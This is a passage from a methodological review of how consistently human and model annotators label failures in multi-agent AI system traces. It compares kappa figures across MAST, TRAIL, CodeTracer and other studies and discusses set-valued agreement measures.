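Three annotators tested the draft of MAST. In round 1, they labeled five traces and reached an average kappa of only 0.24. They then redefined, split, merged, added and deleted categories until they agreed on whether each category was present in each of the five traces. Li, Bahsoon and Chen, who also classified agent failures, also started with low agreement, at a pilot kappa of 0.3 to 0.4.

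For round 2, they labeled five new traces, each from a different system. Cemri and colleagues explain that reusing the old traces would have meant testing on training data. The annotators reached an average kappa of 0.92 at the first attempt. In round 3, they labeled five more traces and reached 0.84. Resolving disagreements took about 10 hours over the three rounds, in addition to the time spent labeling.

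These round-by-round figures come from an earlier version of the paper. In the final version, Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 for the final rounds, the mean of 0.92 and 0.84. The introduction to the earlier version gives 0.88 as the agreement on all 15 traces, but the mean over all three rounds is 0.67.

The team also kept two systems out of the drafting and the first three rounds to test MAST on unfamiliar material. These were OpenManus, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and Magentic-One, which worked on assistant tasks that required web pages and files. Kappa on these traces was 0.79, and the team did not change the codebook afterward.

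The paper is inconsistent about whose labels the 0.79 compares. The introduction gives the figure after a sentence about applying MAST's model annotator to the two new systems, so readers could easily take it for the model's agreement with people. The methods section instead describes a further round of human annotation. The team's released labels support the methods section, because they cover four rounds by three human annotators.

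### Which version of the codebook reached 0.88?

The released file of human labels contains 19 traces, while the final version of the paper reports 21. Rounds 1 to 3 account for 15, which leaves four or six for the unseen systems. According to a note accompanying the file, successive rounds had 18, 17, 17 and 14 categories, and the category codes are not comparable between rounds. The table is based on the assumption that these numbers are in chronological order.

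| Round | Traces | Average kappa | Categories in the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.92 | 17 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.84 | 17 |
| Unseen systems | 4 or 6 | 0.79 | 14 |

On this reading, the annotators reached 0.88 with 17 categories, and 0.79 is the only human kappa for the 14 categories that Cemri and colleagues published. This is an inference, because the note does not match each kappa to a number of categories. The paper describes the round 3 codebook as finalized and the same as in round 2. This fits 17 categories in both rounds, but not a later cut to 14. Anyone could check the inference by recalculating kappa for each round, since the file records each annotator's yes or no for every category.

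The change from 17 to 14 categories did not necessarily lower agreement. If the team only merged categories that annotators confused, the same labels would probably give a higher kappa under the final codebook. If it moved the boundaries between categories, the earlier labels are weak evidence of how consistently people apply the new categories.

Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, a guide to an annotation tool with MAST built in, gives the higher figure, 0.88, as the human agreement for the published codebook's 14 categories. A team using the tool has no good reason to expect 0.88 from its own annotators, because the published evidence for 14 categories suggests 0.79. That figure came from people who may have spent hours discussing earlier versions of the codebook.

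### How much can five traces show?

Labeling five traces with 14 categories takes 70 yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two annotators each mark 11 of them, a little over two categories per trace, and ten of those marks are the same. They disagree on two decisions, which gives:

Po = 68/70 ≈ 0.971

Pe = (11/70)² + (59/70)² ≈ 0.735

κ = (0.971 − 0.735) / (1 − 0.735) ≈ 0.89

If one annotator marks one more category that the other does not, kappa falls to 0.84. If the annotators mark 11 decisions each but have only nine in common, they disagree on four and kappa is 0.78. A codebook with 17 categories would require 85 decisions, but the result would hardly change, since kappa would be 0.90 with 11 marks each and two disagreements.

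MAST's kappas of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.79 could therefore differ by only two or three decisions per pair of annotators. So the decline from one round to the next is not good evidence that the codebook works less well on unfamiliar systems, nor is the 0.92 good evidence that the definitions were nearly perfect.

For the example with two disagreements, the standard-error formula from the previous section gives a 95% interval from 0.74 to the maximum of 1. The formula treats the 70 decisions as independent, although they come from five traces. Suppose both disagreements occurred in the same trace and the marks are spread about evenly across traces. If a researcher resamples whole traces, a third of the resamples will leave out that trace and show perfect agreement. About 6% will include it at least three times, which lowers kappa to about 0.68 or less. The middle 95% of the results runs from roughly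 0.68 to 1. A third annotator would add two more pairs of annotators to the average, but the sample would still be five traces.

Five traces provide even less evidence about individual categories. An annotator who makes 11 marks must leave at least three of the 14 categories unused, and some categories are very rare. In the more than 200 traces that Cemri and colleagues analyzed, mostly with their model annotator, step repetition made up 17.14% of the failures found and ignored input only 0.17%. At 11 marks per five traces, an annotator would make 22 marks over rounds 2 and 3 combined, and the expected number for ignored input would be 0.04. The annotators probably never had a case of it to agree on.

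Pooling across categories produced false agreement in the example with categories X and Y, but it is a smaller problem here. Two annotators who marked the 14 categories at the rates in that collection, without looking at the traces, would have a pooled kappa of about 0.09. To reach 0.88, the three MAST annotators must have agreed about the traces themselves.

### Better definitions or better-acquainted annotators?

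The rise in kappa from 0.24 to 0.92 is too large for small samples to explain. If each annotator made about 11 marks in round 1, a kappa of 0.24 means that two annotators shared only about a third of them. In round 2, they would have shared at least ten of 11. They had not discussed the round 2 traces, so they could not have been repeating answers they had already settled. The way they labeled had changed, and the revised definitions are an obvious explanation. A definition that three people could read in three ways is a defect, and rewriting it helps everyone who uses the codebook later.

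But the annotators had changed as well. They had argued over the same five traces, category by category, and had written the new definitions together. After an afternoon on the failed API calls, Readers A and B might agree that three identical calls are always repetition. They would then label similar traces the same way, and kappa would be the same, whether or not they added that rule to the codebook. If they left it out, a newcomer with only the written definition would have to settle the question that first divided A and B.

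Stopping once kappa reaches a target can also inflate the reported value. Agreement varies from one sample of traces to another, so a team that keeps revising and retesting will eventually draw an easy sample. If the team stops there and publishes that result, the figure will tend to be too high even if every revision was sensible. The bias is worst when the target is only slightly above the true level of agreement and each sample is small.

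This criticism only partly applies to MAST. After reaching 0.92, the annotators tested the codebook on five more traces in round 3, and Cemri and colleagues reported the lower result of 0.84. That is a fairer estimate than 0.92 because they did not choose round 3 for its kappa. Averaging the two rounds brings back some of the bias. The test on unseen systems was a further safeguard, although the paper does not mention new annotators for that round.

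MAST's human study therefore shows that three people who had worked on the codebook together could label new traces consistently. It does not show how much of their agreement came from the written definitions and how much came from their shared experience. That question matters more to most users of the codebook, because they have only the definitions and the published examples.

### Testing a frozen codebook

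A team can freeze the codebook, with no further edits or informal advice about difficult cases, and give it to annotators who had no part in writing it. They get the same definitions and examples that an outside user would get, and they independently label traces that nobody used during the revision. The team decides beforehand how many traces to include and reports the result whatever it is.

The test is more informative if the original annotators label the same traces. If they agree with one another and the newcomers do not, the codebook probably depends on unwritten rules. If the newcomers agree with one another but not with the original annotators, the text is clear but does not mean what its authors intended. Low agreement in both groups suggests that the definitions are still ambiguous or that the traces lack the evidence needed to decide.

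If the newcomers disagree often and the team uses their labels to improve the codebook, the next version needs to be tested on new traces, since the old ones informed the revision. The newcomers will also know too much about the codebook to serve as outsiders again.

A thorough test of rare categories takes a lot of annotation time. A team needs 400 traces to expect 20 examples of a failure that occurs in 5% of them. At 30 to 40 minutes per trace, each annotator would spend 200 to 270 hours. Even then, if agreement matched the earlier example of a rare category, where kappa was 0.58, the 95% interval would run from 0.38 to 0.78.

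An option that takes less work is to search for traces that are likely to contain the rare failure and add them to the sample. This gives the annotators more cases to agree or disagree about. It also raises the failure's prevalence in the sample, which raises kappa, so the result does not measure agreement on ordinary traces. The team should report how it selected the sample and publish the counts for each category.

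### Automating the cycle

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, by several of the researchers behind MAST, describes a program called AdaMAST that uses language models to draft and revise codebooks. AdaMAST writes a separate codebook for each agent system from that system's traces, without human labels. It sorts failures into those of the system as a whole, those of a particular role such as a checker, and those specific to the subject matter, such as breaking a physical law in a science problem.

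The models propose categories for each area, remove duplicates and discard categories that the traces do not support. In 203 recorded runs, this reduced the median codebook size from 24 categories to 20. The codebook shrank in 181 runs and grew in 15.

Four model annotators then test the draft on five traces that the program has set aside:

1. Each model looks for errors independently.
2. The panel compares the results and requires at least two of the four models to support an error.
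3. The models assign the errors to the three areas.
4. They assign a category to each error.
5. They discuss the categories for up to two rounds.

The codebook passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 and its coverage is at least 0.70. The coverage requirement guards against codebooks with no category for many of the failures. If the codebook falls short, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tests the new version on another sample of five traces, stopping after at most five rounds. The models also build up a shared set of decision rules, examples and commonly confused categories.

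That record is better than a purely oral discussion because it preserves conventions that human annotators might otherwise keep in their heads. But it is as much a part of the labeling instructions as the category definitions are, so people who apply the finished codebook without it may not reach the level of agreement measured in the test.

A kappa of 0.75 in this test is also easier to reach than the same kappa in MAST's human study. AdaMAST calculates kappa for the three areas, not for the individual categories. Two models could choose different categories for every error and still have a kappa of 1, as long as both categories for each error belonged to the same area. The models also assign areas after they settle which errors to keep, so the figure appears to leave out most disagreements about whether an error occurred.

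Stopping at the first success adds the bias described above. Suppose a codebook's true kappa is 0.70, the revisions do not improve it, and kappas measured on five traces vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each round has a 31% chance of reaching 0.75. Over five rounds, the codebook has an 84% chance of passing at least once, provided that coverage is high enough. In the round it passes, its measured kappa would average 0.81. A final test on new traces, with no revising or retrying afterward, would remove this bias and take little extra work, since the annotators are models.

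Refinement had a modest effect on codebook size. In 32 runs with a measurable first round of refinement, the median fell from 22.5 categories to 21. Twenty-one codebooks shrank, nine stayed the same size and two grew. The program tends to consolidate categories, although one codebook grew by almost half and another shrank by over 70%. After a cut that large, a higher kappa would be hard to interpret, because the models would have far fewer distinctions to disagree about.

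*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* acknowledges that its agreement test shows whether the categories are used consistently, not whether they are correct. As outside evidence, it uses 117 traces from TRAIL that four experts had labeled with TRAIL's own 20 categories. AdaMAST generated a 29-category codebook without using the experts' labels. A panel of four models then labeled the traces, once with each codebook. The two sets of categories do not correspond one to one, so the paper compared the panel's labels with the experts' in three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures.

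The panel of models agreed more closely with the experts, at least on broad areas, when it used AdaMAST's automatically drafted codebook (kappa 0.682) than when it used TRAIL's (0.516). The experts themselves had used TRAIL's codebook. Human annotators may still find AdaMAST's codebook harder to use, which this comparison did not test.

The result also depends on how many models must report a failure before it counts. The kappa of 0.682 comes from counting a failure area if any one of the four models reports it. If at least two must report it, kappa falls to 0.500, and if at least three must, to 0.307. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* obtains its main result of 0.725 by requiring reports from at least two models, after making the models cite evidence from the trace and letting them discuss their labels once.

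The same experiment offers some evidence on whether discussion makes labels better or only more alike. The experts took no part in the models' discussion, so the models could not raise their kappa with the experts just by agreeing with one another. With cited evidence and a minimum of three models per label, discussion raised that kappa from 0.404 to 0.645. Part of this gain comes from the voting rule, because discussion helps more labels reach the minimum, including correct ones that only one or two models had found at first. When one model was enough, discussion raised kappa only from 0.725 (95% interval 0.651 to 0.796) to 0.761 (0.690 to 0.824), and the two intervals overlap heavily.

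## How closely do independent human annotators agree on what went wrong and where?

When people label agent failures separately, their agreement beyond chance usually falls between 0.6 and 0.8. MAST's three annotators, who wrote their codebook together, started at 0.24 and reached 0.88. How to interpret a value between 0.6 and 0.8 depends on what the annotators had to decide and how much of the work was already done when they began.

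### Categories for isolated failures

The most detailed human-only test of failure categories is in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. Li, Bahsoon and Chen collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where developers publish code and discuss problems with it. They gave each failure four labels:

- The source is the agent's own behavior, external conditions, or a mixture of the two.
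- The stage is the part of the workflow where the failure began. There are five, from the training of the model to the final answer.
- The capability is the skill involved. There are six, including reasoning, acting and self-regulation.
- The type is the specific mechanism, such as tool misuse or an external API failure. There are 65.

The same symptom can receive different source labels. If a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, the source is the agent. If the request was valid and the API was down, the source is external. If the API returned a malformed response and the agent didn't check it, the source is mixed. Annotators may also choose "mixed" when the evidence doesn't favor either side, which would suit the constructed trace because its error message is vague. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures ended up labeled "mixed".

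Li, Bahsoon and Chen blamed the low kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot on ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories, so they wrote more explicit rules. For example, the rules assign choosing the wrong tool while planning to the planning stage, and calling the right tool with malformed arguments to execution. They also class a malformed command as a failure of acting and repeating a failed attempt as a failure of self-regulation.

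They then froze the codebook. The main annotator had five years of professional software experience. For the human-only check, the second annotator, who had 14 years of experience in computer science, practiced on separate material before labeling the 150 GitHub failures and 80 from the literature. This check is close to the test that MAST lacked, but it involved only one additional person, and the paper does not mention whether that person had helped revise the codebook.

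The table below lists the resulting kappas and the approximate percentage agreement each corresponds to, calculated as Po = Pe + κ(1 − Pe). The estimates of Pe assume that both annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the full dataset.

| Decision | Options | GitHub kappa | GitHub agreement (estimated) | Literature kappa | Literature agreement (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
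| Source | 3 | 0.71 | 85% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Stage | 5 | 0.69 | 88% | 0.61 | 71% |
| Capability | 6 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.63 | 70% |
| Type | 65 | 0.65 | 69% | 0.72 | 73% |

The four GitHub kappas are close together, but by estimate the annotators disagreed about the type of 47 of the 150 failures and about the source of only roughly 22. Every type belongs to one source, so any disagreement about the source is also a disagreement about the type. Nearly half of the estimated type disagreements therefore came from disagreeing about whether the agent or its surroundings had failed. When the annotators agreed on the source, they chose the same type about 80% of the time, despite having dozens to choose from.

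The stage labels show the opposite effect. About 77% of the GitHub failures happened during execution, so two annotators would agree on the stage of most of them by chance. The failures from the literature are spread more evenly across the stages. Estimated agreement is therefore much lower for the literature than for GitHub (71% versus 88%), while kappa differs less (0.61 versus 0.69). The samples are too small to establish a difference in kappa. The standard-error formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.56 to 0.82 for GitHub and 0.48 to 0.74 for the literature.

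These annotators had an easier task than someone who reads a trace. They labeled "episodes", short pieces of evidence that each describe one failure. To produce the GitHub episodes, Li, Bahsoon and Chen had a language model split 467 problem reports and proposed code changes into steps with a single fault each. They did not give the model the codebook. People then inspected the boundaries and merged repeated descriptions of the same event. Many episodes also include a developer's account of the problem, and 17 of the 50 in an exploratory check had a visible fix, which gives an annotator a good clue to the cause.

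An annotator with a raw trace has to find a failure, decide where it ends, and decide whether there is another. The kappas don't measure agreement on any of these decisions. The 467 reports yielded 3,654 candidate steps, of which 1,196 qualified as failures, so somebody had to reject about two thirds of them. The second annotator reviewed 50 steps without failures, but the paper gives no agreement figure for them. The study supports only the narrower claim that, once someone has isolated a failure, two people choose the same one of 65 types about 70% of the time.

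The second annotator also saw none of the candidate labels that keyword searches and a language model proposed during the original annotation. For GitHub failure types, human–model agreement in the original process was 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two human annotators. The 0.65 figure better indicates how consistently people apply the codebook.

### The responsible agent and the decisive step

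In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected complete traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs code. Each trace includes every agent's inputs and outputs, the tool logs and a description of the system. Three annotators with at least a year's experience building and debugging multi-agent systems named the responsible agent and the decisive step.

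Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, whereas Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the decisive step would be the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it would be the invented fact.

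In the constructed trace, two annotators correctly applying different definitions could choose steps that are six apart. If the agent's first request was malformed, the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition is at step 2. But the agent could still have sent a correct request at step 4 or step 6, so failure became inevitable only at step 8, when it ended the run.

Annotators cannot examine every way a run might have continued, so they have to judge whether the agent could still have recovered. They may differ about how capable the agent was. In the first round, before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for identifying the responsible agent and 0.64 for identifying the step.

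Lower agreement on the step is expected, because each step belongs to one agent and annotators who blame the same agent may still choose different steps. The difference in percentage agreement is probably larger than the difference in alpha, because a trace has fewer agents than steps, which makes chance agreement on the agent more likely. If chance agreement were 35% for the agent and 5% for the step, the two alphas would correspond to about 82% and 66% agreement.

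The precision of these alphas is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues do not report how many traces were labeled by more than one annotator. They write that they distributed the traces evenly among the three annotators, but at least some traces must have had two or three, since calculating alpha requires multiple labels for the same trace. They also do not specify how alpha treated the distance between steps. If choosing steps 4 and 5 counted as a smaller disagreement than choosing steps 4 and 12, an alpha of 0.64 would be less impressive than if every mismatch counted equally.

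After the first round, the annotators discussed every trace that any of them had marked as uncertain. This can miss disagreements between annotators who were each confident, like Readers A and B. In a final round, each annotator checked a subset of the others' labels, which would catch some of these disagreements.

### Working backward from a failed test

*CodeTracer* reports somewhat higher agreement on location. A second annotator independently labeled a random 15% of the traces, and kappa for the "error-critical step" was 0.73. If the 15% refers to the 3,326 runs left after filtering, the sample was about 500 traces, by far the largest among these studies, so sampling error is a minor concern.

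The annotators had several advantages, including the reference solution for each task and access to the software environment to check ambiguous cases. Each annotator also received all 15 available runs of a given task, produced by different models and agent programs. After seeing 15 attempts at the same bug, an annotator knows where agents tend to go wrong. Annotators also all start from the failed test and trace backward, and the guidelines settle some borderline cases in advance. For example, a partly correct code change counts as incorrect by default, and a setup failure caused by a network problem counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided it.

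However, the paper's authors did the annotation, so the kappa has the same limitation as MAST's. Outsiders with only the written guidelines might agree less.

A kappa for steps is easier to interpret than a kappa for common categories, because two people are unlikely to choose the same step by chance. If each failed trace has one critical step among 30, a kappa of 0.73 means that the annotators chose the same step in about 74% of failed traces. That calculation assumes that only failed traces counted, but the paper does not specify which traces it included. Successful traces have no critical step, and the tests had already shown which ones were successful. If a third of the sample were successful traces and they counted as agreements, the same kappa would correspond to only about 65% agreement on the failed ones.

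The annotators also gave each critical step an error type, such as a wrong hypothesis or an unproductive loop, but there is no agreement figure for those labels. Two annotators may often have found the same step and explained it differently.

### When the log omits what the agents saw

Who&When, the set of 184 failure logs that Zhang and colleagues labeled, provides much weaker evidence about agreement. Calculating kappa requires at least two independent labels for the same log, but the experts began by dividing the logs among themselves. The share of cases they marked as uncertain measures only their confidence, because two people can both be unsure and still choose the same step.

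Some of the uncertainty may have come from the logs, which record what each agent wrote but not everything it received, such as its role instructions or the part of the conversation it could see. When an agent ignores a fact that appeared earlier in the log, a reader can't tell whether it overlooked the fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues concluded that a developer could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of the 184 cases. In one case, they reran the original system to recover the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity.

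The 21% is the researchers' own assessment, and they did not have human annotators label the same runs with and without the inputs. They did test a model annotator this way, and its accuracy on the decisive step fell from 30% to 17% when they removed the inputs and the system description. People's accuracy may fall less, since they can guess more about what a system would normally pass to each agent, but their guesses may also differ.

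The two datasets also divide runs into steps differently. Who&When uses several entries to record Magentic-One's coordinator reasoning about the task and selecting the next agent, so some of its logs have far more steps than model calls. Two annotators could agree that the coordinator made a bad decision but choose different entries for it, which a strict comparison of step numbers would count as a disagreement.

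### TRAIL's measure of agreement

Deshpande and colleagues describe the agreement behind TRAIL as high, but they measured how many spans reviewers changed rather than how often annotators agreed with each other. Their four annotators went through the spans of each trace, which are the recorded units of activity, such as a model call or a tool call. For each error, they recorded the span, category, evidence and impact. Reviewers then checked 63 traces and revised 5.63% of 444 spans from software-repair runs and 5.31% of 697 spans from question-answering runs, or about 62 spans in all.

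These figures are rates of revision and are not corrected for chance. The reviewers appear to have started from the existing labels, and they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen independently. An annotator starting from an unlabeled trace would also have to find every error, while a reviewer might skip an unmarked span without examining it closely.

Most spans in TRAIL contain no errors, which makes a low revision rate easier to achieve. Annotators found errors in 575 of the benchmark's 1,987 spans. At that rate, about 330 of the 1,141 reviewed spans would have been marked with errors. If all the changes were to those spans, the reviewers revised almost one in five of them. The true rate depends on how many changes added an error to an unmarked span, which the paper does not report.

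The revisions are more useful for showing which categories cause trouble. In the software-repair runs, a third of the revisions concerned "Resource Abuse", the category that includes repeated tool calls. Luan and colleagues' annotators and Readers A and B also had trouble with repetition. In both sets of runs, revisions also often concerned unsupported statements by the agent. Deshpande and colleagues did not have annotators check facts outside the trace, so one who happened to know that a statement was false could mark it, while another might see nothing wrong.

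The revision rate also combines disagreements about a failure's category with disagreements about its location, which isn't always obvious. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that some failures emerge across a run and may not belong to any single component. They discuss a TRAIL trace in which an agent had to find two figures in an online video and made up an answer. The human annotators identified four problems: poor retrieval, resource abuse, a formatting error and a hallucination.

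Madvil and colleagues' automated evaluator found the formatting error and the hallucination by examining spans one at a time. It detected the poor retrieval and the resource abuse only when it assessed the agent's behavior as a whole. An annotator who marks resource abuse in TRAIL still has to attach it to a span. In the constructed trace, that span could be the first repeated call, at step 4, or the next one, at step 6. Annotators who choose different spans may still understand the failure in the same way.

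Some indirect evidence suggests that TRAIL's locations are not arbitrary. When Madvil and colleagues tested their complete evaluator on the software-repair traces, human annotators had also marked 86% of the spans it flagged. However, the developers were testing their own system, and the result measures agreement between a model and people, not how often a second person would have marked the same spans.

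### What the figures have in common

The following table includes the MAST results from the previous section. It leaves out reviews of labels drafted by a model, such as the one by Ríos-García and colleagues. It also leaves out Luan and colleagues' work, where annotators had to choose a whole set of categories for each run.

| Study | Labels to choose from | Items | People | Result | Conditions |
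|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, GitHub | 65 types | 150 episodes | 2 | Kappa 0.65 | One isolated failure per item; second annotator saw no earlier labels |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, literature | 65 types | 80 records | 2 | Kappa 0.72 | Same |
| Chen and colleagues, agent | Agents or components in the system | Unstated part of 220 traces | 3 | Alpha 0.72 | Full inputs, outputs and tool logs |
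| Chen and colleagues, step | Steps in the trace | Same | 3 | Alpha 0.64 | Same |
| *CodeTracer* | Steps in the trace | Random 15% of traces | 2 per trace | Kappa 0.73 | Authors as annotators; reference solutions and working environment |
| Cemri and colleagues, rounds 2 and 3 | Probably 17 categories, yes or no for each | 10 traces | 3 | Average kappa 0.88 | Annotators had revised the codebook together |
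| Cemri and colleagues, unseen systems | Probably 14 categories, yes or no for each | 4 or 6 traces | 3 | Average kappa 0.79 | Agent systems not used to draft the codebook |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 20 categories and a span | 63 traces | 4 annotators, plus reviewers | 5.4% of spans changed; no kappa | Review of existing labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents and steps | 184 logs | 3 | 15% to 30% marked uncertain; no kappa | Logs divided among the experts |

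Comparisons within a study are the most informative because the annotators and the material stay the same. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more about the agent than about the step, and the two annotators in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* agreed more about the source of a failure than about its type, so the broader decision was more reliable in both studies. A researcher who only needs to know whether to repair the agent or its tools can therefore rely on these labels more than one who needs the exact mechanism.

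*CodeTracer*'s kappa of 0.73 for the step is higher than Chen and colleagues' alpha of 0.64, but the two studies differ in many ways. *CodeTracer*'s annotators may have agreed more because they had reference solutions, because they had written the guidelines, or because a failed test gives a clearer starting point than a wrong answer. The difference may also come from how each paper defines the step. The papers don't contain enough information to separate these explanations.

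Ranking the codebooks by kappa would be even less meaningful. MAST's annotators decided whether each category was present anywhere in a trace, so they could agree on a category while thinking of different events. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, annotators chose exactly one type for an event that someone had already identified. The codebooks also cover different failures. When Li, Bahsoon and Chen matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 categories, 63% of their GitHub failures had no MAST equivalent. In a fair comparison, the same newcomers would label the same traces with each codebook, and even then the simpler codebook might have a higher kappa because it makes fewer distinctions.

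As a rough guide, when annotators had many options and chance agreement was therefore low, two of them chose the same step or type in about two thirds to three quarters of cases. One person's label for the decisive step is thus a reasonable lead for a developer who will test it, but it isn't reliable enough to use as an answer key.

### Trace length, expertise and fatigue

Long traces give annotators more places to overlook an error, so agreement probably falls as traces get longer. The human studies do not test this directly. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, *CodeTracer*, Chen and colleagues and Deshpande and colleagues report agreement for a whole sample or dataset rather than by trace length. Comparing studies does not settle the question either. The lowest kappa for categories in the table comes from short episodes and the highest from MAST's very long traces, but familiarity with the codebook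 could easily have outweighed any effect of length.

Models locate errors less accurately in longer traces. Deshpande and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between trace length and accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One traces, a model annotator found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. They suggest that early planning mistakes often have no visible effect until much later. The same delay could make these mistakes hard for people to locate.

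But these scores treat the human labels as correct, and the labels may be less reliable on long traces. Suppose two steps are equally defensible in 10% of short traces and 40% of long ones, and the final label records only one of them. A model that always chose a defensible step, picking at random when there were two, would score 95% on the short traces and 80% on the long ones, so it would appear less accurate on long traces even though all its choices were defensible.

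The *CodeTracer* team could use its existing annotations to check whether annotators also agree less on long traces. It already groups traces by length (up to 15 steps, 16 to 40 steps, and more than 40 steps) to test automated methods, and it could calculate the human kappa for each group. Lower agreement on long traces would not show that length itself was the cause, because harder tasks tend to produce longer traces. The paper acknowledges that its labels involve interpretation, especially in long runs where exploration and code changes are mixed together.

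None of these four studies directly compares experts with beginners either. All of them used annotators with relevant technical experience. The two annotators in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* had 5 and 14 years of experience, but a single pair cannot show whether that difference caused any of their disagreements. Experience could raise agreement, because it helps people recognize familiar faults, or lower it, because it also gives them their own ideas about what a competent agent should have done. To test its effect, a team would need to have several experts and several beginners label the same traces, then compare agreement within and between the two groups.

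Fatigue is plausible given the amount of reading. Zhang and colleagues' three experts averaged 28 hours each on their logs. If TRAIL's four annotators divided its traces evenly, each spent about 20 hours on the initial labels. None of the four studies compares labels from the beginning and the end of the work. A team could test for fatigue by giving each annotator the traces in a different random order and including a few of them twice, some within the first hours and some near the end. If annotators contradicted their own earlier labels more often late in the work, fatigue would be a likely cause. The repeated traces would also suggest an upper limit on agreement between annotators, since two people are unlikely to agree with each other more often than each agrees with themselves.

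## What happens to agreement when one trace shows several failures?

A failed run often goes wrong in more than one way. Luan and colleagues labeled 536 failed web runs for SymFail, and the final labels average 2.77 categories per trace, although the codebook has only four. TRAIL has 841 errors in 148 traces, almost six per trace. Krippendorff and Craggs (2016), in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, say that each annotator usually gives each item a single value. When a trace has several failures, two annotators can agree on some and disagree on others, so researchers have to decide how much to count partial agreement.

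### Why two annotators list different failures

One annotator may miss a failure. In the constructed trace about the delivery address, a hurried annotator might not notice that the calls at steps 2, 4 and 6 have the same parameters. She would accept the label "step repetition" if someone pointed this out, so rewording the definition would not help.

Two categories may also overlap in meaning. At step 8, the agent ends the run without changing or checking the address. One reader could call this premature termination and another could call the same event missing verification, and both definitions fit.

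Annotators may also label different events in the same causal chain, even if they agree about everything that happened. In one trace, a vague error led to repeated calls, and the run ended with a false report. Annotator A placed the start of the failure at step 4, and Annotator B at step 8.

Madvil and colleagues found similar problems in TRAIL's published labels. TRAIL defines "Goal Deviation" as deviating from the task or subtask, and "Instruction Non-compliance" as failing to perform the task and doing something else instead. TRAIL's codebook lists the first as a planning error and the second as a reasoning error. In one trace, a model skipped the search tool it had planned to use and made up an answer. The annotators gave that step both labels, so an error count would include the same behavior twice.

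In another trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators sometimes attached the error to the model's step, which produced the bad arguments, and sometimes to the tool's step, which failed as a result.

Madvil and colleagues also found a label that contradicts its trace. An annotator marked "Resource Abuse" because the agent supposedly repeated a search with an empty query. In fact, the agent searched twice with real queries, and it sensibly simplified the second after an error message recommended a less specific one.

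Madvil and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in TRAIL because they were testing their own evaluator against its labels. Their examples show that these problems occur, but the paper gives no error rate, so we can't tell how often.

To tell the causes of disagreement apart, annotators need to record the step and the evidence behind each label, as well as the categories for each trace. If two annotators cite the same step under different categories, the categories probably overlap. If they cite different steps and one step led to the other, they probably labeled different links in the same causal chain. If one annotator has no label anywhere near the other's, that annotator most likely overlooked the failure.

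### Correlated categories are not always confused categories

Researchers sometimes look for overlapping categories by checking which ones occur together. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three groups, which they take as evidence that the groups capture different things. Correlations between individual categories were as high as 0.63. If two categories each appear in 20 of 100 traces, a correlation of 0.63 means that about 14 traces have both.

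Annotators might be labeling one event twice in those 14 traces. One failure can also cause another. An agent that does not recognize when to stop will probably repeat steps, and both labels would then be correct. Both failures could also be common in the same badly designed system, which would produce a correlation when researchers pool traces from several systems.

Annotators can also confuse two categories that are not positively correlated. In the earlier example of merging categories, two annotators noticed the same 20 cases of missing information but chose different categories in eight of them. Neither annotator assigned both categories to the same trace, so the correlation between the categories was slightly negative, at −0.11.

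A better test is to count how often one annotator chose the first category and the other chose the second for an event they both noticed. This requires two independent sets of labels, while calculating a correlation requires only one.

### Measures for sets of labels

Suppose Reader C joins Readers A and B. Reader A marked step repetition and missing verification, and Reader B marked only missing verification. Reader C marks step repetition, missing verification, and premature termination.

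The strictest measure is exact-set agreement, which is 1 if two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Jaccard similarity gives partial credit by dividing the number of labels both annotators used by the number at least one of them used. Readers A and C share two labels out of three, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/3, or 0.67.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a stricter form of partial credit. MASI multiplies Jaccard similarity by a factor that depends on how the sets relate:

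- 1 if they are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks
- 0 if they have nothing in common

Reader C's set contains Reader A's, so their MASI similarity is 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.44.

| Readers | Exact-set agreement | Jaccard | MASI | Agreement on 14 yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 93% |
| A and B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 93% |
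| B and C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 86% |

The last column treats each of MAST's 14 categories as a separate decision. Its values are high because the readers all left eleven categories unused, which counts as agreement on each one. If the codebook had 65 categories, Readers A and C would agree on 98% of decisions with the same labels.

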